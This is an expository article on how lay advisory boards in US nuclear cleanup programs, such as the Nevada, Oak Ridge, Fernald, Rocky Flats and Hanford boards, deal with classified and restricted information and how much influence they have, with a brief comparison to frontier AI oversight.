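# Lay oversight bodies and restricted information in nuclear and dual-use programs

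## Restricted information and the bodies that admit lay members

Lay oversight bodies are boards and committees that give members of the public a part in examining government or scientific work. A lay member holds a seat to bring a public, community or worker viewpoint, not as a specialist or an official, though the member may know the subject well. In nuclear, weapons and biological research programs, oversight is harder for these bodies because part of the record is restricted information, which law, contract or policy withholds from the public. Oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, now faces the same difficulty because developers keep much of the evidence about those models private.

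Residents of southern Nevada encountered the problem of restricted information in work on groundwater. Between 1951 and 1992 the United States carried out 828 underground nuclear tests at the Nevada Test Site, some of them at or below the water table. In 2002 the Department of Energy offered a volunteer board of local people the chance to choose a site for a new well, as the board recalled in *Recommendations for proposed well locations in the Pahute Mesa Area* (2007). The board proposed three wells, on and near Western Pahute Mesa, where 18 of the tests took place. According to the department, the members' main question was whether the department would locate the contamination before it reached "someone's private water well". Among other factors, they considered the amount of contaminants available for the water to carry.

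*Nevada Test Site Radionuclide Inventory, 1951–1992* (Bowen, Finnegan and colleagues, 2001) gives totals for the radioactive material left underground in the main testing areas, but the figures for single tests are in a classified companion report. An explosion's residue depends on its yield, its fissile material and its ratio of fission to fusion, so figures for a single test would reveal information about that weapon's design. Even the area totals needed the department's approval for declassification (Smith, Finnegan and Bowen, 2003). A board member could learn the total left underground in an area, which sets an upper limit on what might reach the water, but not which test had left the most.

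It is hard to tell how much this hindered the board. In *Well Siting Recommendation to DOE From the Nevada Test Site Community Advisory Board*, Reid and Neill (2006), whose research the department funded, describe the gaps that worried board members as mostly geological, such as fractures and faults that the groundwater model represented poorly. Area totals may be good enough for deciding where to drill, but they are a weaker basis for judging how contaminated the water downstream of a particular test could get.

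The hazard is real, though it may be remote. In 2009 samplers found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a well beyond the site's boundary, at 60% of the federal drinking water standard. The well is on a military range, about 25 miles from the town of Beatty, according to Nye County. A contractor's expert told the board that contaminated water was unlikely to flow south into inhabited areas for at least 1,000 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Very low likelihood of Nevada groundwater plume reaching civilization any time soon*. The work continues, and contractors drilled two wells on the mesa in 2025, according to handouts for the Nevada Site Specific Advisory Board's *Full Board Meeting* (2026) in June.

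### Kinds of restricted information

Which rule keeps a fact secret matters a great deal to an outsider, because it settles who can release the fact.

*Restricted Data* covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Under the Department of Energy's rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018), new information that fits this definition counts as classified, even if nobody has marked it, until the department's classification director determines its status. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can also find in writing that an idea a private citizen developed without a government contract is Restricted Data. Restricted Data has no automatic expiry date.

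The Department of Energy can declassify much of this material alone, but it needs the agreement of the Department of Defense where the information relates mainly to the military use of weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the President settles any disagreement between the two departments. They can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Members of the public may propose information for the Department of Energy to declassify.

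*National security information* is the more familiar kind of government secret, about defense or foreign relations. Here an official has to decide, under an executive order, that the information needs protection, and that protection can expire on a set date. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) found that declassification required several agencies to agree, and that they often did not. The Council therefore saw an opportunity in the nuclear category, where the Secretary of Energy could declassify many areas of Restricted Data without other agencies' agreement.

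*Controlled unclassified information* is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. An executive order (Federal Register, 2010) created the category to replace an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of agency labels. Agencies can lift the control themselves. In September, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) told them to attach an end date or a triggering event to every item and to maintain a process for challenges. Such labels tend to spread. In 1981, Congress created one called unclassified controlled nuclear information, mainly to keep information such as floor plans of nuclear facilities from terrorists. The National Research Council found that by 1995 the Department of Energy was applying it to a wide range of technical data, and the Council had heard no persuasive case for keeping it as a special category.

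This system does not cover *commercial secrets*. The company that owns them can publish them at any time, but an agency that received them in confidence generally cannot. No government office is responsible for reviewing them for release as they age.

Information may remain out of public reach even after a restriction on it is lifted. By 1995 the Department of Energy had made all information on environment, safety and health unclassified in principle, but much of it was in documents that also contained information that was still classified. Each of these documents needed a declassification review, in which officials clear a document, redact it or withhold it. The department believed it held about 280 million classified pages, and the National Research Council estimated that reviewing them by the standard methods would take almost 9,000 person-years.

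A lawsuit over radioactive releases from Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, shows how restricting information can affect trust. Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997), a panel that advised the department on openness, described the case. The plaintiffs asked for documents on nuclear material that the plant could not account for. In December 1995 the department estimated that it would have to review 11,000 pages. By February the estimate was 670,000. The court also held the department in contempt for failing to produce documents as agreed. Officials insisted that little of use would survive redaction, but the plaintiffs did not believe them and had no way to check in advance, so the review went ahead. It cost millions of dollars, and the plaintiffs eventually agreed that it had been largely a waste.

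### Clearance and need to know

One obvious remedy is to let a trusted outsider see the information. If it is classified, the outsider needs both a security clearance and a need to know. A security clearance is an official finding that a person may receive classified information; the Department of Energy's Q clearance covers Secret Restricted Data and above. A person has a need to know a particular item if they require it for an authorized task. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2012) required an "authorized holder" of nuclear secrets to have both.

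A member of a lay oversight board can see restricted information only if the member has a clearance and the board's task calls for that information. For example, a weapons engineer with a clearance who joins a residents' board advising on cleanup priorities cannot see the test-by-test inventory if the board's task does not call for it. The wording of the task therefore matters as much as the background check, and the agency usually writes the task.

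Members who gain access to restricted information also accept limits on what they can say about it. A cleared member who has read the inventory may tell the neighbors "I am satisfied" but not why. Controlled unclassified information and commercial secrets need no clearance, but the holder will usually require a lawful government purpose or a signed confidentiality agreement before sharing them, and the agreement can limit what members say in much the same way.

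### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most American bodies of this kind that advise a federal agency work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which applies to committees that the President or an agency sets up or manages to get advice. There are about 1,000 such committees in any given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

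Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed, though this requirement is less strict than it sounds. The current regulation, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), directs agencies to consider the groups that a committee's advice might affect and to recruit broadly, but it does not reserve a seat for a resident or a worker.

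The duties of openness are firmer. Under the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), meetings are open to the public, the agency must announce them in advance, and anyone may file a statement. The public may inspect the papers that a committee receives or produces, except those exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. To close a session, the head of the agency or the President must give written reasons drawn from the exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act. The Digital Media Law Project's *Access to Federal Advisory Committee Meetings* lists classified matters first among these exemptions, which also include trade secrets. A closed session still needs detailed minutes, and the committee must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. Members without a clearance must leave a classified session along with the public.

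Some work is exempt from the open-meeting rules. Members may meet in private to collect information or analyze an issue, as long as they do not deliberate. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is generally exempt too. In Nevada, a subcommittee did most of the research on the wells.

The sponsoring agency keeps a great deal of power over the committee. It writes the charter, which fixes the committee's scope, and must file it before the committee can meet. Most committees expire after two years unless the agency or the President renews them. A federal officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, attends and may adjourn the meeting. Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, members serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them. In February 2025 the General Services Administration, which oversees the Act across the government, terminated its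 own advisory committee on open government, citing the new administration's priorities, FedScoop reported. Agencies must have procedures to stop the appointing authority from improperly influencing a committee's advice, but the regulation (eCFR) creates no right that a member, or anyone else, could enforce against the government.

### Advising, reviewing and deciding

Lay bodies differ in whether they may use what they learn to advise, review or decide. A body that advises makes recommendations that an official can refuse. A body that reviews examines a particular piece of work or evidence and reports whether it is sound. A body that decides makes decisions that others must act on.

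The Nevada groundwater program has involved all of these at once. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers reviewed the department's cleanup strategy at the board's request. The board drew partly on that review when it advised on where to drill. The technical group that sites the wells agreed to explore the advice and try to incorporate it if technically and financially feasible, which left the decision with the department and its experts. Nevada's environmental regulator decides whether the groundwater model is good enough to close the cleanup.

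Committees governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally only give advice. A committee that mainly makes or carries out government decisions counts as "operational" and falls outside the Act, and such a committee needs specific authority from a statute or the President. Lay people vote on approvals in other settings, such as the biosafety committees of research institutions.

An oversight body with broader powers needs access to more information. Someone advising on priorities can often work from totals and summaries, but a reviewer who sees only a summary can't assess the work it describes.

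### Why seat lay members at all

One reason to admit lay members is their local knowledge. People who draw water from private wells know where the wells are and who drinks from them, and they may raise those matters before the questions that interest a modeler.

Another reason to admit lay members is that acceptable risk is partly a matter of values. Hydrologists can estimate where contaminated water will be in 1,000 years, the period the Nevada forecasts cover, but they can't determine from hydrology alone whether that period is long enough or how sure the department should be before it stops drilling. The people who would bear the consequences have a fair claim to be asked.

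Lay members can also act as a check on secrecy that mainly serves the people keeping the secret. Most overclassification probably happens without any bad motive. The National Research Council pointed out that a mistaken release may be irreversible, so officials have every incentive to classify too much, but it still takes someone with a different incentive to push back.

Another reason is public trust, which agencies themselves tend to cite. The Department of Energy has to move and store radioactive material near people's homes, and Meserve and colleagues argued that suspicions of hidden risks and concealed accidents would make that harder. This reason calls for the most caution, because a board's presence can reassure everyone else even if its members see little and do not make the program more trustworthy.

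The usual worries about lay members are competence, leaks and capture by the sponsor. Volunteers on the Nevada board were able to learn hard technical material, but it took them years, and the work fell to the few members who could spare the time. Leaks are serious because old secrets can stay dangerous. In the 1980s Iraq based its uranium enrichment program on an American design from the 1940s that nuclear powers had long abandoned. Meserve and colleagues used this case to argue for care in declassifying even obsolete technology. Their argument is a good reason to guard weapon designs, but it does little to justify withholding how much tritium is in the water.

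Giving lay members the expertise they lack seems to me to lead too easily to their capture by the sponsor. The Nevada volunteers got their technical support, their record-keeping and even the question they worked on from the department they were advising. This doesn't mean their advice was wrong, but a board that learns a subject entirely from its sponsor will have trouble noticing what the sponsor has left out.

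### Ways of handling the secrecy

Programs that admit lay members have handled restricted information in several ways, and some have combined them. The simplest is to work from the public record and accept its gaps, as the Department of Energy's site boards do. Citizens can also press for declassification to expand that record. A government can clear some lay members to read the secret material on everyone else's behalf. A community can rely on a technical adviser who answers to it, not to the program, to examine the evidence. Where the law gives people a right to information, they can demand documents from an operator and appeal if it refuses. An institution can also seat community members on the laboratory committee that reviews experiments, often before they begin.

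## Who sits on the Department of Energy's site boards and what they can see

The Nevada volunteers who proposed the wells belong to one of eight site boards, which are local chapters of a single federal committee, the Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board. The boards advise the department's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up after decades of nuclear weapons work. Members advise on cleanup and waste, and they mostly avoid restricted information by working from material that the department can also give to the public.

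### Where the boards came from

When the department created its cleanup office in 1989, it had 107 contaminated sites in 35 states and little idea of how much work they needed, according to a history by department staff (Borak, Gilliland and colleagues, 2015, *U.S. DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board*). In 1992 the department joined talks on cleaning up federal facilities. The Keystone Center, a nonprofit that manages environmental conflicts, brought together federal agencies; state, tribal and local governments; and environmental, community and labor groups. In February 1993 the participants recommended advisory boards at individual sites to involve local people more directly in cleanup decisions.

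The Department of Energy set up one committee with local chapters to avoid chartering a separate committee for every site, so a meeting of the Savannah River board in South Carolina legally counts as a meeting of the national committee. The government approved the charter in May 1994, with plans for about 400 members, 15 to 30 at each site. By January 1996 the committee had members from eleven sites, according to the *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (1996), which the department issued with the Environmental Protection Agency.

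The current boards at Hanford in Washington State, Savannah River, Idaho and Nevada date from 1994. Boards followed at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in 1995, Paducah in Kentucky in 1996, northern New Mexico in 1998 and Portsmouth in Ohio in 2008. At least five other boards have closed, including those at Rocky Flats and at Pantex in Texas.

In the 1996 guidance, the two agencies said they wanted the boards to supply principles, priorities and values. They cited the board at Fernald, Ohio, as a good example because its members had chosen to focus on the site's future use rather than review every interim report. A board that takes on this role also needs to see less information.

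### Members and their sponsor

The Department of Energy's *Advisory Board Charter*, filed with Congress on March 31, 2026, provides for about 160 members across the eight boards. Members need no expertise, but most must live or work in counties near the cleanup. They serve two-year terms, up to six years in total, and a site manager can request an exception only after a thorough search has found no viable replacement.

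The 22 volunteers listed as voting members in the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) included the owner of a plumbing and construction business, a retired cafeteria manager, an insurance agent, a preschool assistant teacher and a funeral director. At least seven had trained or worked in the nuclear field or for one of the department's contractors, among them a former manager of the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. This is unsurprising in a town that the nuclear program built. Their experience gives the board useful knowledge, but it also means that some members depend, or once depended, on the department for their living.

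The charter allows contractor employees to serve if their employer does not pay them for board work. But the Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies Desk Reference* (2022), which sets the boards' operating rules, requires employees of the main site contractors to get a written exception and to stay out of votes that would affect their own finances. At Hanford, unlike the other sites, members represent particular stakeholder groups.

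Board members are unpaid. The 1996 guidance allowed the department to pay people whose viewpoint a board needed and who certified that they could not otherwise serve, but the 2026 charter budgets nothing for this. An earlier charter, quoted in the 2022 rules, called for members to reflect the community's "ethnicity, age, and gender", while the 2026 charter requires only a balance of community viewpoints.

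The boards cost about $2.9 million a year. About $89,000 of this reimburses costs such as members' travel, and nearly all the rest pays for federal staff, meetings, administration and contractors. The charter lists no separate sum for independent technical advice, although the operating rules allow field offices to pay for it.

The department controls who sits on the boards and much of what they discuss. Its assistant secretary for environmental management appoints and removes members, and the operating rules allow a membership to end "without notice". Federal officials approve each board's bylaws and annual work plan. Under the charter, the boards' duties are solely advisory, and they give advice on the cleanup program "at the request of" the assistant secretary or the site managers.

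Delays in approving members can weaken a board as much as removing them. In reports that the Department of Energy (2026) collected for a spring meeting of the boards' chairs, Hanford's board complained that the department had not approved new members and some returning ones in time for terms due to start in October 2025. Those awaiting approval could help draft advice in subcommittees but could not take full part in board meetings.

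The department renewed the site boards' charter in 2026 but decided to discontinue a separate expert panel that had advised the cleanup office for 30 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Administration not renewing nuclear cleanup advisory board*.

### One recommendation, from briefing to reply

In 2025 the Oak Ridge board sent the department one recommendation of its own, on the cleanup budget for fiscal year 2027. The papers record most of the steps it went through.

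On May 14, Thompson briefed the board members on how a budget request goes from the department to the White House budget office and then to Congress (*FY 2027 Budget Development/Prioritization Input*, 2025). Thompson was an acting division director at the Oak Ridge cleanup office, so the members learned about the process from the office whose budget they were about to discuss.

On May 28 the board's main committee, to which every member belongs, discussed the cleanup priorities that the office had identified. The procedure for what follows is in the meeting packet for the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board's *Monthly Meeting* (2025) in August:

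- The committee decides whether to make a recommendation, with a subject expert on hand to answer questions.
- A small group of members writes a draft. Staff may help with the background, but the advice itself has to come from members.
- The committee votes on the draft or sends it back for more work.
- The board's officers may make minor edits before they put it to the full board.
- The full board debates it and votes. If the vote is not unanimous, the dissenters may attach a minority opinion.

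The finished draft supported the cleanup office's plan and praised the office's record. It recommended full funding, and extra money wherever possible. Its seven priorities included continuing to demolish contaminated buildings and to dispose of uranium-233, a fissile material left over from reactor research.

The Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board approved *Recommendation 258* (2025) on August 13 and sent it on August 26, according to the cover letter. The Oak Ridge Office of Environmental Management (2025) replied on September 15, well within the department's 90-day target.

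On six of the seven points, the office said it would continue the work. The other was a request to speed up construction, above all of a plant to treat mercury pollution at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge. The office replied that the project had "encountered issues" and that it planned to pause construction in fiscal year 2026 while the department worked out what to do next.

The department's operating rules call for it to state clearly whether it accepts or rejects each recommendation, and to give a substantive reason for any rejection. The answer on the mercury plant contains no such statement. A reader can infer that the board asked for acceleration and got a pause, but can't tell what had gone wrong. The office wrote that the board already knew of the problems. The office quickly agreed to the other points, but this is weak evidence of the board's influence because the board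 had mostly endorsed what the office already planned to do.

A more recent exchange, about a new landfill for cleanup waste, was more detailed. Members heard about the project in March 2026 and toured the site. They approved the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board's *Recommendation 260* (2026) on May 13, and the office answered on June 29.

Much of the Oak Ridge Office of Environmental Management's *Response to the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board Letter Recommendation 260* (2026) describes plans already in place and public meetings already held, some in 2018. But the office also agreed to evaluate whether the new landfill's water treatment plant could handle leachate (contaminated water that drains out of waste) from the old landfill. This is an engineering idea, although the board's own written advice is that members should concentrate on goals and avoid "moving into project management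 and engineering". The exchange suggests that lay members can contribute to technical details when they have seen the site and had time to ask about it.

### What members can see

The charter doesn't mention restricted information. It neither grants nor forbids security clearances, classified briefings or access to controlled unclassified information for members, and it doesn't list the documents a board is entitled to receive.

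The operating rules mention security as a possible reason to close a meeting, but their provisions on appointments, members' duties and records do not mention clearances. Members without clearances could not stay for a classified session.

Recruitment does not involve clearances either. Volunteers fill out the Department of Energy's application sheet, *Site-Specific Advisory Board Membership* (2025), with their name, home county, contact details and reason for wanting to serve, and include a résumé if they have one. Both citizens and legal residents may apply, whereas a clearance ordinarily requires citizenship.

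The 1996 guidance addresses the question most directly. Under it, field offices were to give boards timely access to information that mattered for cleanup decisions, and to make sure that any document they gave a board was "also made available to the general public". The operating rules also apply the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that the public have access to a committee's papers. An office can't give out restricted documents on those terms, so in law a member can ordinarily see about what any other resident can.

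A clause in the conflict-of-interest rules forbids members to use "inside information" from their service for private gain, so the department evidently thought members might hear something before the public did. But the clause covers only profiting from information and does not set up a way to share secrets in confidence.

In practice, members get much better access than their neighbors, because officials bring the information to them and answer questions. In June 2025, two officials briefed the Oak Ridge board on demolition at Y-12 and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They said that one former uranium enrichment building had mercury-contaminated pipes in its basement, and that crews had pumped more than 12 million gallons of water out of another in less than two years. One member asked whether the laboratory had the same water problem, and another asked whether any of the material could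 be recycled. The minutes list 11 board members and one member of the public as present, and nine board members as absent.

Board members also see the work in person. Hanford members toured a mock-up of equipment for treating tank waste and watched an emergency exercise that simulated an airliner crashing into an area of waste tanks. Nevada members watched technicians inspect waste with X-rays and went to New York to observe a facility evaluation. These visits can prompt questions that slides would not, though the department still chooses what to show.

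The department also has some control over what members hear. Under the operating rules, headquarters reviews presentations to the boards "as required", but the rules do not specify what reviewers look for. Checking for classified information would be one legitimate purpose, but reviewers could also remove material that is merely embarrassing, and a board would have difficulty telling the difference.

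Members also have sources of information outside the department. State regulators and the Environmental Protection Agency send non-voting representatives to Oak Ridge's meetings, where they can question the department's account in front of the board. A board may also ask the department to pay for an independent technical review. The 1996 guidance said such a review might be needed for people to trust the technical work, and told local programs to budget for it. But consultants had to coordinate with the department and its regulators to avoid slowing the cleanup, and these rules do not entitle them to classified records.

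Because site board members work without secrets, they, unlike cleared members, can give neighbors the full reasons for a conclusion, and anyone can check the documents. The operating rules require members to speak for themselves, not for the board, when they talk to other community groups about their position, but they can still discuss the evidence.

### What the cleanup limit avoids and what it removes

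Limiting the boards to cleanup prevents most conflicts with secrecy, since environmental information is unclassified in principle. To give useful advice on a landfill, members need to know about groundwater, waste volumes, cost and the likely future use of the land, but not how a warhead works, even if the waste came from building one.

Because the boards deal only with cleanup, their work seldom involves classified information, but this limit gives members no way to resolve the cases where it does. At the March 2026 briefing, officials told members that one of the Oak Ridge landfills takes classified waste, according to minutes from the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board (2026). Members can know that this waste exists and where it goes without knowing what it is. The problem was more serious in Nevada, where the classified figures for individual tests bore directly on a question within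 the board's scope.

Limiting the boards to environmental management also excludes questions that residents may care about more than the cleanup. At several sites, the department still does nuclear work next to the areas it is cleaning up. A separate part of the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, is responsible for nuclear weapons. Under the 1996 guidance, field offices refer matters outside environmental management to the appropriate officials. A resident who raises one may get an answer, but the board doesn't take up the question.

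At Savannah River, the boundary can look odd to outsiders. The Savannah River Site Citizens Advisory Board's *Recommendation 365 Plutonium Processing* (2019) dealt with six metric tons of surplus plutonium. The board could address this material because the cleanup office was responsible for diluting and disposing of it. The recommendation called plutonium highly toxic and warned of the risk of nuclear accidents.

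The weapons agency also plans to make new plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, at the site. SRS Watch, an advocacy group that monitors the site, pointed out in *SRS Citizens Advisory Board to Meet Sept. 16-17 at Univ. South Carolina* (2024) that pit production and tritium, a gas used in weapons, belong to the weapons agency and fall outside the board's work. The board can therefore discuss the hazards of plutonium the country no longer wants, but not whether to bring new plutonium work to the site or how much risk it would add, although both are part of the risk to people who live downwind.

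The dividing line seems to depend more on which office is in charge than on the kind of work. In spring 2026 the Savannah River board's listed interests included recovering uranium at H Canyon, a chemical separation plant, and producing a more enriched type of reactor fuel. This is a kind of production, but it is part of the cleanup office's program. The lists of topics in the boards' governing documents have also become narrower. The 2022 rules included nuclear materials management and risk assessment, which the 2026 charter omits. The charter's list gives only examples, however, so the department could still ask for advice on both.

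The boundary keeps members away from classified information, such as the design of a pit, by excluding whole programs, including much that officials could discuss in public. A board could examine evacuation plans, traffic, the waste a new plant would produce or its demand for workers without learning anything about a weapon's design.

A change of management would not necessarily bring those subjects back. Exchange Monitor reported that the Savannah River board heard about plans for the weapons agency to take over the site from the cleanup office, and that an official promised to share "concrete valid information" when there was some. Under the 2022 rules, however, a board's mission stays the same whichever part of the department runs the site, so a board would still advise only on the cleanup under the weapons agency.

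## What the site boards changed and what they could not

The site boards have given the cleanup office a great deal of advice. *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* (King, 2026) reports that the Hanford board alone had issued 326 pieces of formal advice by August 2026. This count is weak evidence of influence, because much of the advice may have endorsed existing plans, as the Oak Ridge budget recommendation did. Crediting a board with a change requires some reason to think the department would otherwise have acted differently. The formal evaluations of the boards mostly did not address that question and instead assessed how well the boards worked as forums.

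### What the evaluations measured

In 1995 a steering committee of board members and department officials agreed on six goals for judging the boards. In 1996 and 1997 the department surveyed people involved in the boards' work, including members, its own liaison staff, and state and federal regulators. Performance varied widely between boards and changed significantly over time. Most respondents had a stake in the result, so the surveys are a better guide to where participants were dissatisfied than to what any board achieved.

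The department asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a contractor-run government laboratory near Hanford, to find out why the boards differed so much. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Local Site-Specific Advisory Boards* (Bradbury and Branch, 1999) describes nine boards that researchers visited between March and December 1998. On visits of three to five days, they watched meetings, read minutes and recommendations, and interviewed board members for about an hour each. They also interviewed regulators and staff from the department and its contractors.

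Bradbury and Branch studied the quality of discussion among board members and with the public and the officials they advised. Where discussion was weak, boards were less able to reach a consensus, give independent advice or keep the community informed. Bradbury and Branch traced the differences between boards to six factors: the community around the site, the board's membership, its goals and commitment to consensus, its internal procedures, its contact with the wider public, and how engaged the department and regulators were.

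Boards at sites that only did cleanup were likely to have an easier time than boards at sites with controversial defense programs. The nine boards included one at Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and one in northern New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At such places, a board that can discuss only the waste may look evasive to its neighbors or to some of its own members.

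Boards that deliberately included the department's critics, and looked for agreement between them and the other members, came closer to the department's stated goals. Boards also needed senior officials to take an interest, because without it members could conclude that the work was pointless and become hostile or apathetic, or leave.

Bradbury and Branch studied how boards talk, with the stated aim of helping them learn, not singling any out for praise or blame. They did not try to establish which cleanup decisions would have gone differently without a board. Scheduling problems also kept the researchers away from the Fernald board, which has perhaps the best claim to have influenced a cleanup.

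A second study from the laboratory, *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (2003), did include Fernald among the seven sites it covered between January and June 2002. Bradbury, Branch and Malone asked people whether taking part had helped them get their issues onto the agenda, influence decisions, build respectful relationships with officials, and hold the department to its commitments.

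All of this depended on information. Bradbury and colleagues called open disclosure necessary but not sufficient. Without it, people could not frame the issues, offer useful advice or check what the department had done. They also found that when the department stopped releasing something it had routinely released, many interviewees took this as a sign that it was no longer committed to public participation at all, and thought less of the whole program. An official who withholds a document, even for a good reason, may therefore lose people's trust on unrelated subjects.

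At many sites, the boards had become the institutional memory of the cleanup. Department staff came and went, but long-serving board members remembered what earlier managers had promised and why. The boards were less successful at interesting the wider public, a problem that came up often in the interviews.

According to the people interviewed, the cleanup office's new leaders had carried out a "Top-to-Bottom Review" and proposed faster cleanup plans without first consulting the boards. In 2002, many interviewees were uncertain at best about the department's commitment, and some were dismayed. Savannah River was the exception, but the researchers had visited it before these changes came up for discussion. Bradbury and colleagues also reported a concern that the department, as the only sponsor, could withhold information from the boards, or limit or abolish them.

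The department ran or paid for all of these evaluations, and its public participation staff reviewed the 2003 study before publication. This is a reason to discount the praise a little and to take the criticism seriously, since the researchers had nothing obvious to gain by telling their client that its neighbors distrusted it.

### Fernald: waste and future land use

The Fernald plant, in farmland northwest of Cincinnati, made uranium metal for the weapons program from the early 1950s until 1989. Uranium had reached some neighbors' wells, and residents had sued. In 1993 the department set up a citizens' task force, which later became the site board. John Applegate, a law professor, chaired the task force, which had to advise on what to do with a very large volume of contaminated soil and debris.

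The members began with the future use of the land, because that determines how clean the soil has to be. A family that lives on the land and grows food there will swallow and inhale far more soil than someone who walks through it. If the land must be safe for the family, the uranium limit is lower and more soil has to be dug up. The members weighed these trade-offs with a planning game that showed how much waste each choice would produce.

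In 1995 the Fernald board's members recommended ruling out homes and farms on the site and protecting the aquifer beneath it. They also proposed sending the most contaminated waste to disposal sites elsewhere and keeping the larger volume of less contaminated material at Fernald in an engineered disposal facility. This was a concession, since they might have preferred to see all of it leave. The Department of Energy broadly followed the advice and finished the main cleanup in 2006. Most of the land is now a nature preserve.

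Supporters have credited the task force with saving more than $2 billion, but that figure depends on the comparison. The savings are enormous compared with digging up everything and shipping it across the country, but the department might never have paid for that. Burying most of the waste on site was also cheaper, so officials had a strong reason to choose it even without the task force.

The task force's main contribution was probably local consent. If the department had proposed burying uranium waste above an aquifer it had already polluted, the neighbors would have had good reason to fight the plan, which could have delayed the work for years. The same proposal was much easier to accept from a group that included some of those neighbors. The task force seems to have made an affordable plan possible sooner, which is very valuable but different from changing the department's mind.

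### Rocky Flats: recalculating the soil limit

The case for influence is stronger at Rocky Flats, which made plutonium parts for weapons. In 1996 the department and its regulators set an interim limit of 651 picocuries of plutonium per gram of soil, above which they would take action. (A picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute.) Many local people thought the limit was far too high. They pressed for an outside check, and the department agreed to pay for one directed by a local oversight panel.

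The panel hired Risk Assessment Corporation, a firm led by the radiation scientist John Till, as its independent technical adviser. In 2000 the firm recommended a limit of 35 picocuries per gram, almost 19 times stricter.

For both calculations, the analysts chose the largest annual radiation dose they would allow a future occupant of the land, estimated how much contaminated dust and soil that person would take in, and solved for the concentration that would produce the dose. The agencies reached their figure of 651 by allowing a hypothetical resident 85 millirem a year, while Till's firm used 15 millirem.

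In this kind of calculation, the dose is proportional to the concentration. Lowering the dose from 85 to 15 millirem while keeping the agencies' other assumptions would therefore reduce the result from 651 to about 115 picocuries per gram (651 × 15/85). The rest of the reduction, from 115 to 35, came from different assumptions about exposure, most importantly that a grass fire might strip the land of vegetation and let the wind pick up far more dust.

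More than half of the disagreement, in proportional terms, was therefore about how much risk to accept. Residents are entitled to an opinion on that without training in physics. The rest was technical, and residents needed an expert to find it.

The agencies then reworked their own calculations. In 2003 they adopted a limit of 50 picocuries per gram for the top three feet of soil, about one-thirteenth of the 1996 figure and much closer to the independent result. They accepted much higher concentrations below that depth.

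The agencies had already committed to a figure when local people objected to it and an outside expert identified specific assumptions that the agencies then had to defend or change. It is very unlikely that the limit would have fallen so far without that pressure, for which the oversight panel and other local critics deserve credit along with the site board. Some revision might have happened anyway, because the 1996 limit was interim and Congress decided in 2001 that the site would become a wildlife refuge, which changed the assumptions about who would spend time there. The new number also does not represent a thirteenfold reduction in the plutonium left behind, because the limits are looser at depth.

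The recalculation also had the advantage of needing almost no secret information. Soil samples, wind speeds and breathing rates reveal nothing about the design of a weapon, so Till's firm could publish its reasoning and anyone could dispute it. The plaintiffs in the Rocky Flats lawsuit, by contrast, wanted records of missing nuclear material, which were secret.

### The 2026 changes at Hanford

In November 2025 the department's assistant secretary for environmental management cited Rocky Flats as proof of what his office and a community could do together. Walsh (2025) wrote to the boards' chairs that it was important to him that stakeholders "continue to have a voice in the cleanup process". On August 12, 2026, the department announced that it would rebuild the Hanford board.

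The Hanford Advisory Board was the largest of the boards and the least like the others. Exchange Monitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move* reported that 28 of its 38 seats belonged to particular interests and 10 to the public at large. About 70 people took part, counting alternates. Seats went to local governments, labor unions, environmental groups, universities, public health organizations and the state of Oregon, which lies downstream on the Columbia River. The board's older rules, in its *Membership Nomination Appointment Process*, gave a seat to each tribe whose treaty rights the cleanup affected: the Yakama, the Umatilla and the Nez Perce.

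From October 1, the Hanford advisory board would have about 20 members, all at large. Members would speak only as individuals, even if they worked for a union or belonged to a tribe. The Department of Energy offered the tribes nonvoting liaison seats. King, who has covered Hanford for nearly 20 years, said in an interview that the department and the White House would choose the members (Frost, 2026, *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board*).

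The department also revoked a memorandum of understanding that it had signed in June 2008 with Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency, the two regulators of the cleanup. The board had advised all three agencies, and all three had to respond. After 60 days' notice, the board would advise only the department. According to Exchange Monitor, the department said that the three had spent months trying to revise the memorandum without agreeing, and that it was open to negotiating a new one.

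The change in who receives the board's advice may matter more than the loss of seats. The state and the Environmental Protection Agency can require things of the department that a group of volunteers cannot, so when the old board told all three agencies about a problem, it reached two that could act if the department did not. Ryan Miller, a spokesman for Washington's Department of Ecology, told King that the state had valued getting consensus advice directly from such a varied group. State officials can still attend meetings and read what the new board writes, but no one will be obliged to advise them, and they will not be obliged to respond to the board.

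#### The department's reasons

In its announcement, *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026), the Department of Energy justified the new model by saying it would put more emphasis on people who live near Hanford, open seats to interested citizens, improve continuity and efficiency, match the other seven boards, and comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

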